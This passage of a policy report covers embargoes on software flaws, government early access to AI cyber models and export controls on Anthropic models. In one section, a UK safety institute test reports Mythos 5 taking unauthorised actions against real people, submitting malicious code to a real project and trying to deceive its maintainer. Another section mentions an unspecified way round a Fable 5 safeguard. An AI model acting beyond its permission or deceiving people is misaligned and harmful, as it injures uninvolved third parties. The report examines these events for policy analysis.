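Vanhoef told OpenBSD about the flaw on 15 July and suggested a patch. At the time, he expected to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that developers find it discouraging to write a fix and then hold it back for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef let the project fix the flaw quietly, which it did on 30 August. By then, CERT/CC had joined the effort and told many more vendors, and publication had moved to 16 October. For almost seven weeks, anyone who studied OpenBSD's change might have worked out how to attack other vendors' unpatched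 software.

In 2017, the researcher Mathy Vanhoef gave OpenBSD, a small operating system project, early notice of the KRACK flaws in Wi-Fi security. OpenBSD quickly released a patch before the embargo ended. It had Vanhoef's permission, though people often say it broke the embargo. Vanhoef later called that permission a mistake because others could have discovered the flaws by studying the patch, although nobody is known to have done so. He said that OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

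### Meltdown and Spectre: seven months for the largest firms

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the Spectre flaw to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and a related flaw, Meltdown, soon afterwards. Both let a program read memory it should not see. On a shared cloud server, that memory could include another customer's data. Fixing the flaws required changes to processors' built-in software, operating systems and cloud services, so the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to disclose them, far longer than Project Zero's usual 90 days.

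Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had months to prepare. FreeBSD received a confidential briefing in late December, but OpenBSD heard nothing. De Raadt called this "selective disclosure". Smaller cloud companies, including OVH, Scaleway and Packet, learned of the flaws from the news and set up a chat channel to share what they could find out.

The secret came out early because outsiders noticed hurried, unexplained changes to Linux. On 2 January *The Register* reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips, and the companies published the details the next day. The US government's cyber emergency team had not been told either. Intel said it had planned to brief the government before the agreed date, but that the leak had prevented this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, had known earlier.

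No wave of attacks followed, so the harm to smaller companies was mostly a frantic week and awkward questions from customers. Even after seven months of preparation, Intel's first update made some machines restart, and on 22 January the company told customers to stop installing it.

### Microsoft and the SharePoint attacks

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security vendors details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so that the vendors can update their antivirus programs and firewalls to recognise an attack. The same details would help an attacker, and in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking them.

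Attacks on SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents on their own servers, raised suspicions of a second leak. A researcher had demonstrated the underlying flaws at a hacking contest in May 2025. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said Microsoft told programme members about them on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July, the day before it released the patch. Attackers then found a way round the patch and broke into about 400 organisations before Microsoft finished a better one.

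The timing fits a leak, but nobody had publicly proved one when Microsoft acted. Attackers already knew from the contest that SharePoint could be broken into, and they could have searched for the flaws themselves. Most of the damage also came after the patch, when attackers could work from its published code. Even so, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get a general description when the patch comes out. This closes one possible route for a leak, but honest Chinese security firms now protect their customers later than their foreign competitors do.

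### PHP in October 2026

In the most recent case, restricted models helped find the flaws that an embargo then kept secret. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer first noticed the problem in 2024 while fixing a different issue from an outside audit. When a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP sometimes kept half-finished data and later treated it as complete. At the time, nobody knew how to turn this into an attack. Every possible fix risked breaking other software or making PHP easier to crash, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

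In 2026 the foundation scanned PHP with Claude Mythos and joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. The programme gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). As part of the programme, the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August. Given three reports in two weeks, a criminal with a good model could plausibly have found the problem too.

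PHP's developers now had to fix the mistake everywhere it occurred, along with a second flaw in which one request could reuse memory left over from another. They also had to warn many people. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team had no direct contact with, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that would patch late. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) cites Nils Adermann, a foundation board member, as saying that close to 100 vendors were eventually working towards the same date.

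The two flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release. On 20 October a user of the Hacker News forum posted their catalogue numbers and said that they allowed a complete takeover of servers (Poireault (2026), *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The user later said they had not known about any restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but the foundation complained that copies had spread and helped others develop their own exploits (Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The PHP team moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

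Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, didn't wait that long and published versions of PHP containing the fix at 07:41 that morning. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that much was already public and that the flaw was easy to find. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only unsuccessful probing, and that Chainguard had not consulted the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately. Anyone could download Chainguard's versions, so its decision protected more than its own customers. But distributors were still packaging the fix, so attackers had six hours to study it before most users could install it.

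Lorenc's best argument is that the flaw was easy to rediscover. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That hint was enough for the company to find the flaw itself that night, using a leading AI model and a basic prompt. The forum post gave everyone a better hint four days later. Such easy rediscovery makes Project Zero's 2025 policy of naming affected products after a week look riskier, although companies that depend on those products can use the warning too.

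Organisations that could not patch at once had to choose between keeping their sites available and protecting them from attack. On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), and some Japanese banks went offline. The official releases covered only PHP 8.2 and later. The PHP team helped distributors adapt the fix for older versions, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

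### Did the PHP embargo prevent a disaster?

Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Amazon later traced attempts back to 17 October, before the leak. Most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, according to experts cited in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026).

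That changed within a week, and by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also added both flaws to its list of those attackers are known to have exploited. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records more than 209,000 attempts on the company's decoys by 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same internet address.

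The most serious report came that day, when Corvin (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and broken into a network linked to the US government. If that is right, there were victims a week after the patch. Still, Whittaker (2026) concluded on 30 October, in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, that defenders had largely averted mass break-ins.

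The embargo helped, because patches and firewall rules were available when it ended, before most attackers were ready. The difficulty of the exploit probably helped as much. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched another seven critical vulnerabilities on 19 November, one of them left by an incomplete fix for the October flaws.

### What recurs

These cases lasted from less than a week to seven months. Only KRACK stayed secret from the public until the date its coordinators finally chose, with no early attack or change of plan.

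| Case | First private notice to publication | What upset the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 6 days after OpenSSL heard | A second discovery |
| KRACK | About 3 months | Nothing, although one patch was public for 47 days |
| Spectre | 216 days | Press reports, 6 days early |
| SharePoint | 14 days after security vendors heard | Attacks a day before the patch |
| PHP | 71 days | A forum post, a video and an early patch |

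Secrets become harder to keep as the list of people told grows. If each member has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, a list of 10 has about a 90% chance of keeping the secret, and a list of 100 has only about a 37% chance. These figures are invented, and some leaks come from outsiders who notice odd activity, as happened with Spectre. But the growing risk of a leak explains why the linux-distros mailing list allows no more than two weeks of secrecy, and why coordinators hesitate to add one more small company.

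The organisations left out are usually those that nobody on the list knows. OpenBSD and the smaller cloud companies were excluded even though they had competent staff and many users. People also overlook small projects whose software they rely on. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the web's security depended on it.

Deadlines seem to make vendors act. Project Zero said in 2020 that 97.7% of the flaws it reported were fixed within its deadline, whereas some had taken more than six months before the team existed. PHP's developers had worked on their problem intermittently for about two years, then fixed it in 71 days once outsiders were waiting. A working exploit probably influenced them more than the deadline did, so the case is weaker evidence for deadlines than it first appears.

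### How far does the comparison with AI models go?

An enterprise-only release resembles an embargo in its purpose and who usually benefits, and it can leave out the same kinds of small organisation.

But an embargo covers one flaw and ends when the flaw is published, at which point OpenBSD has the same information as Google. The advantage from access to a model can last longer, because the model can keep finding flaws in other programs and its developer never has to release the unrestricted version to everyone. When Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants in October, OpenAI was about to release a stronger model to a small group, so organisations outside that group could catch up on one model and immediately fall behind on another.

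Project Zero can set a deadline for Microsoft because it already holds information that Microsoft wants kept secret. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable leverage over either company's access rules. Each company decides when the danger from its model has passed, and it earns money from the model in the meantime.

A developer that discovers misuse of its model can close the account, whereas nobody can take back knowledge of a leaked flaw. Closing accounts helps only while the model stays on the developer's computers. If thieves copied its weights, the developer could not cut off their access or fix the problem with a patch, while even a widely leaked flaw becomes harmless on a machine once its owner installs the fix.

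The linux-distros test would also work well for deciding who gets AI cyber capabilities first. The test is whether an applicant can quickly fix things for people outside its own organisation, and a small project can pass it. Anthropic estimated in June that an attack on most partners could affect 100 million people. That estimate measures how many people a flaw could harm, but not how quickly a partner would fix it.

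AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find a flaw during an embargo, which is a reason to keep embargoes to days rather than months. But PHP's developers needed ten weeks of urgent work after they understood the danger, and their fix was still incomplete.

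## What do governments do with first access?

A government that gets a powerful model early can use it to repair its own computers or to break into other people's. Some agencies do both. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the country's most sensitive networks and spies on foreign ones. Suppose it finds a flaw in a router that an American hospital and a foreign ministry both use. If it tells the manufacturer, the hospital gets a patch but the NSA loses a way into the ministry. Keeping quiet leaves the hospital exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

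A spy agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may gain a lot by leaving it unfixed. Most companies with access to restricted models have no such incentive. A bank, for example, gains nothing from leaving a flaw in its own software. The United States and China both made rules about such flaws years before AI could find them in large numbers.

### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw secret

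The American rules are called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" here means competing interests). Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, a federal agency that learns of a new, publicly unknown flaw normally has to submit it to a board of representatives from ten departments and agencies. They are Defense (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice, State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office. The NSA also runs the secretariat.

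The board considers how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw, and how useful it is for spying, police work or military operations. It also considers how companies and other countries would react if they learned that the US government had known about it. Members vote if they cannot agree. If they decide to disclose the flaw, an agency should tell the vendor within seven working days where possible. They review any decision to keep it secret every year.

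Some flaws never reach the full board. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company may prevent disclosure, and the charter exempts certain sensitive operations described in a classified annex. In 2016, under an earlier version of the process, the FBI paid outsiders to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details.

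There is little public evidence on results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. An official report for 2023 lists 39 disclosed flaws, including ten that the board had considered in earlier years, but does not give the number the government was still keeping secret.

When a government keeps a software flaw secret, attackers can steal its exploit and use it, as happened in the best-known failure. The NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw for more than five years before Microsoft patched it in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's stolen exploit, EternalBlue. In May, the WannaCry attack used it against unpatched computers, disrupting at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

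The US board that decides whether the government discloses software flaws or keeps them secret meets monthly, and it would struggle with the number of flaws AI can find. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD alone produced several dozen findings, about as many as the whole US government disclosed through the board's process in 2023. The board's 2017 charter also tells it to consider how likely an adversary is to discover the same flaw. If several researchers with AI tools now report the same Linux bug on the same day, the argument for keeping a flaw secret is weaker than it was in 2017.

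### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of network products, including software, to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule also forbids people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Anthropic found that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, so the ministry will usually know about a flaw well before users can protect themselves.

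In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, to the Apache Software Foundation, which could fix it. The ministry still suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because the company had not told the government quickly enough.

In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. A year earlier, Microsoft had suggested that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. This evidence is suggestive, but the hackers could also have become better at finding flaws themselves, and no attack appears to have been publicly linked to a particular report. The rule also requires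 companies to fix flaws promptly, which may have helped some users.

The rule may apply to foreign companies that do business in China. If so, a Glasswing partner that used Mythos to find a flaw in a product it sells there would have to report the flaw within two days to the Chinese government, which Anthropic had not chosen as a partner.

### Which agencies had access in 2026?

The NSA had access to Mythos Preview at least seven weeks before CISA did, the civilian agency that helps protect American power plants, banks and government offices.

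| Date in 2026 | Government body | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| April | UK AI Security Institute | Tests Mythos Preview |
| By 19 April | NSA | Uses Mythos Preview |
| 21 April | CISA | Has no access to Mythos Preview |
| About 10 June | CISA | Gets full access to Mythos Preview |
| Later in June | Parts of the NSA | Lose Mythos 5 |
| By July | CISA | Scans government code with Mythos |
| By November | NATO | Uses OpenAI's cyber models |

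The NSA's access was surprising because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which had tried to cut Anthropic off in February by calling it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Despite Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a source who said other parts of the department were also using Mythos. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model.

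CISA had to wait for access to Mythos even though Anthropic had briefed it around the time of the April launch. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The losses may have made CISA less ready to use the model, but they do not explain why it had no access. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that other agencies were also unsure how to get Mythos or what they could do with it. CISA still lacked clear guidance from the White House when it got full access, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

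By July a CISA team was reportedly using Mythos to look for flaws in government software, and had already found a "large number" of them, according to anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine. CISA's delay probably mattered more to the public than the NSA's early start, because CISA's main job is to get flaws fixed.

In June the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic to withdraw the newer model, Mythos 5, and some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* adds that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

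The same article contains the best public clue to what the NSA had been doing with Mythos. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that the model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA's red teams had been testing the security of internal networks. Those teams had also lost access, because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. If the official is right, the export order interrupted defensive work.

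NATO's access is better documented, though mostly by its supplier. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, says that the alliance's communications agency gives NATO's core institutions access to advanced cyber models. Those institutions had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which is heavy use but doesn't show how many flaws they fixed. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, lists ENISA and French, German, Polish and Ukrainian government bodies as also having access. The Polish response team CERT Polska found six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik released patches, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen, so anyone with a MikroTik router could benefit.

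### Are there limits on offensive use?

The published limits cover some attacks but leave much open to interpretation. OpenAI says its government programme is for "authorized security work" such as reviewing software and testing fixes. In May, it said its Trusted Access scheme would still block even vetted defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into third parties' systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones in April.

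Limiting use to "authorised" hacking is less useful for a state than for a company. A security testing firm needs permission from the target's owner, but a spy agency may have its own government's permission to break into a foreign ministry. OpenAI's rule about third parties' systems seems to forbid such break-ins, but outsiders cannot tell how it applies to classified work.

Anthropic restricted Glasswing to defence, and its current programme is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military or intelligence customers. The two contract terms that caused the dispute with the Pentagon are narrower, and neither concerns hacking foreign computers. No public evidence shows that the NSA used Mythos to attack anyone, but this is not very reassuring because the agency would rarely have an interest in revealing such an operation.

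Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise used OpenAI's Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human control. The exercise trains red teams and practises offensive operations, so some of what participants learned could help them attack as well as defend.

### What the order of 2 June changed

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set out a way for the government to see powerful models before other outsiders. Under the order, officials must develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold within 60 days. The NSA's director consults CISA's director and several other officials, then decides whether a model passes that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

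For such models, the order called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its unfinished model would be covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

The 30 days therefore come before the selected companies get the model. If a model has a seven-month lead, as Epoch AI estimates for Mythos Preview, a full review would use about a seventh of it before those companies could start looking for flaws. A draft from May allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials wanted 14. A 90-day review would have used nearly half of the same lead.

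Agencies could make this delay worthwhile by using it to find dangerous flaws and telling vendors about them. But the order does not require them to disclose what they find, and it does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The framework is supposed to set conditions on how the government uses a model, so it may include a disclosure requirement. The order also gave the NSA a part in planning a clearinghouse that would find flaws and coordinate patches, even though the agency sometimes wants flaws to stay secret.

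The government had other routes to early models. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre would get versions with fewer safeguards or none, and that evaluators from across the federal government could take part. Evaluators need these versions to measure what a model can do, but the same versions are also the most useful to an attacker.

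### The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6

The new arrangement had its first real trial in late June, before the framework existed, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

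About 20 companies got the limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about its partners' participation. It also opposes making the practice "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

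OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after a thirteen-day delay. The delay gave officials a little more time for tests, but the partners had barely enough time to find and patch one serious flaw at the average pace Anthropic reported. OpenAI had not rated even the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as Critical for cyber risk. The delay was short enough to do little harm to the companies that waited, so it is hard to judge from this case how a longer delay would work.

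### What is in the August framework?

On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, and people briefed on those meetings described some of its contents to reporters.

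The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access is useful because a company could otherwise use a dangerous model internally while officials were testing it.

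The framework explicitly exempts open models from restrictions after release, Axios reported on 4 August. The exemption covers the kind of model that the British authorities later linked to the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, explains that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. But some makers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

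Nobody outside the process knew who would count as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could be one. A small security firm could not tell whether it qualified or what it would have to do to qualify.

### Would officials favour friendly firms?

There are good reasons to give a government some say in who gets access first. A developer earns money by releasing its model, so it should not be the only judge of whether the model is safe to release. Officials may know from secret intelligence which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, and can ask the developer to give those systems' suppliers early access. They can also test a model on classified networks that no company may enter, and CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install patches. The British institute's tests of Mythos Preview were valuable because they gave the public evidence about the model that didn't come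 from Anthropic.

However, a government can test a model without controlling who its customers are. The UK institute could test Mythos Preview without choosing the companies in Glasswing. In the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI supplied company names and the government gave feedback on them but published no criteria. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites critics who feared discrimination because companies had no way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the system an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

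The legal ban on a mandatory licence may give developers little protection, because a developer that exercises its right to refuse may expect trouble from the government later. That fear is reasonable given that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge found was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also notes that some AI developers had donated to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions, and that Trump is open to direct appeals.

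This shows that favouritism would be easy, but it doesn't show that any happened. No company is publicly known to have lost its place in the GPT-5.6 preview for political reasons, and the NSA used Anthropic's model during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Officials may have chosen the firms that could do the most for security. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the selection criteria and which firms officials turned down.

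### When a British test reached a real software project

Privileged access can also endanger people who have no part in it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Nolan notes that the institute traced these actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

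In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute said in October that no harm had resulted. When the institute repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often.

The institute had good reason to test the model without its usual safeguards, since that is how a government learns what an attacker might do with it. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part and got nothing in return. The institute began to build stricter network controls and live monitoring, which would reduce the danger to other projects. It also published what had gone wrong. An American agency doing classified tests might not be able to publish its mistakes, and an affected maintainer might then never learn where the malicious code had come from.

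## What happens when export controls decide who may use a model?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national in the world from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most customers did not regain access until 1 July.

The order relied on export control law, which governments wrote mainly for goods that cross a border. They had applied it to computer security twice before, to encryption in the 1990s and to hacking tools after 2013. Both times, the rules also hindered people trying to protect computers.

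### How export control works

The US Commerce Department controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of them. An item can be a physical product, software or "technology", the legal term for information needed to develop, make or use a product.

Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell a security product to a bank in Brazil. It first checks whether the product is on the list. If so, it checks whether that kind of product needs a licence for Brazil. If it needs a licence and no exception covers the sale, the company has to apply to BIS and wait for an answer. Even an unlisted product can need a licence if the government is worried about the buyer or the intended use.

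An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If the Texas company explains controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule covers only the "release" of technology or source code (the form of a program that people can read), so letting the engineer run a finished program does not count.

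BIS can also tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic received one in June.

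### Encryption in the 1990s

Until late 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could sell it at home but usually had to weaken it for customers abroad. Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the time, offered an American version that could use 128-bit secret keys and an export version that kept only 40 bits of the key secret.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find an export-grade key in eight days. By January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, had solved a similar challenge in three and a half hours. Many Americans also used the weak browser because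 it was easier to download.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he would need an arms exporter's licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing scheme was unlawful. The appeal court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. Despite this, people often cite the 1999 ruling as a final victory.

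The White House announced looser export rules for encryption in September 1999, and they took effect in January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Foreign firms were already selling strong encryption, so the old limits cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone determined to get it.

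Many servers and browsers still accepted the weak settings long after the export rule ended, so that they could communicate with old software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker on the network trick a browser and a website into using an export-era key. By then anyone could break such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with valid certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's.

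Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar flaw in another method of agreeing on keys. After a week of preparation, they could break an individual connection in about a minute. The flaw affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

Katie Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on these rules. In the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that the encryption controls "sparked a wildfire of global exploitation". Researchers showed that the controls had left many people exposed, but nobody has publicly shown that criminals used FREAK or Logjam on a large scale.

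### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members, about 40 countries, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control, and each country then writes its own rules. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists, mainly because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

The controls defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then either extracts data or makes the computer run someone else's instructions. They covered the tools for creating, delivering and controlling such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

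The last part caused most of the trouble. A good vulnerability report often explains how to get past a program's protections and run an outsider's code, which somebody developing intrusion software would also need to know. A researcher in Ohio who sent such a report to a software company in Germany might therefore have been exporting controlled technology.

In May 2015, BIS published a draft US rule that would have required licences for exports to every country but Canada, with almost no exceptions. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences, and that its engineers had to be able to discuss a flaw wherever they were. Under the deemed-export rule, even two colleagues in the same American office could have needed a licence to discuss one. After more than 250 comments, most of them critical, the government dropped the draft and renegotiated with the other Wassenaar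 members.

Moussouris was one of the technical experts on the American side. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her view that the 2013 wording accidentally covered disclosure and incident response. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for either purpose, so a researcher could now send the full details of a flaw to whoever was responsible for fixing it.

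BIS published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar members agreed on the control. The rule includes an exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and it covers government users in countries such as China and Russia only in a few cases. It also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the tool to break into a system without permission.

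This was a large improvement, but using the exception safely still takes some legal work. A company has to know which country its contact is in and whether the contact is acting for a government. Microsoft objected that these checks would slow researchers who work across borders, but BIS kept them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, with filters to stop people using it for hacking. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

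On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his company's researchers had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials told Anthropic about the weakness without explaining why they thought it so dangerous.

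Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 that Friday evening. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person "wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

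The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Anthropic had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. A list attached to his second letter named US organisations that could again use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 remained under export controls and that Lutnick could change the list at any time.

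Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

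### How serious was the weakness Amazon found?

Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

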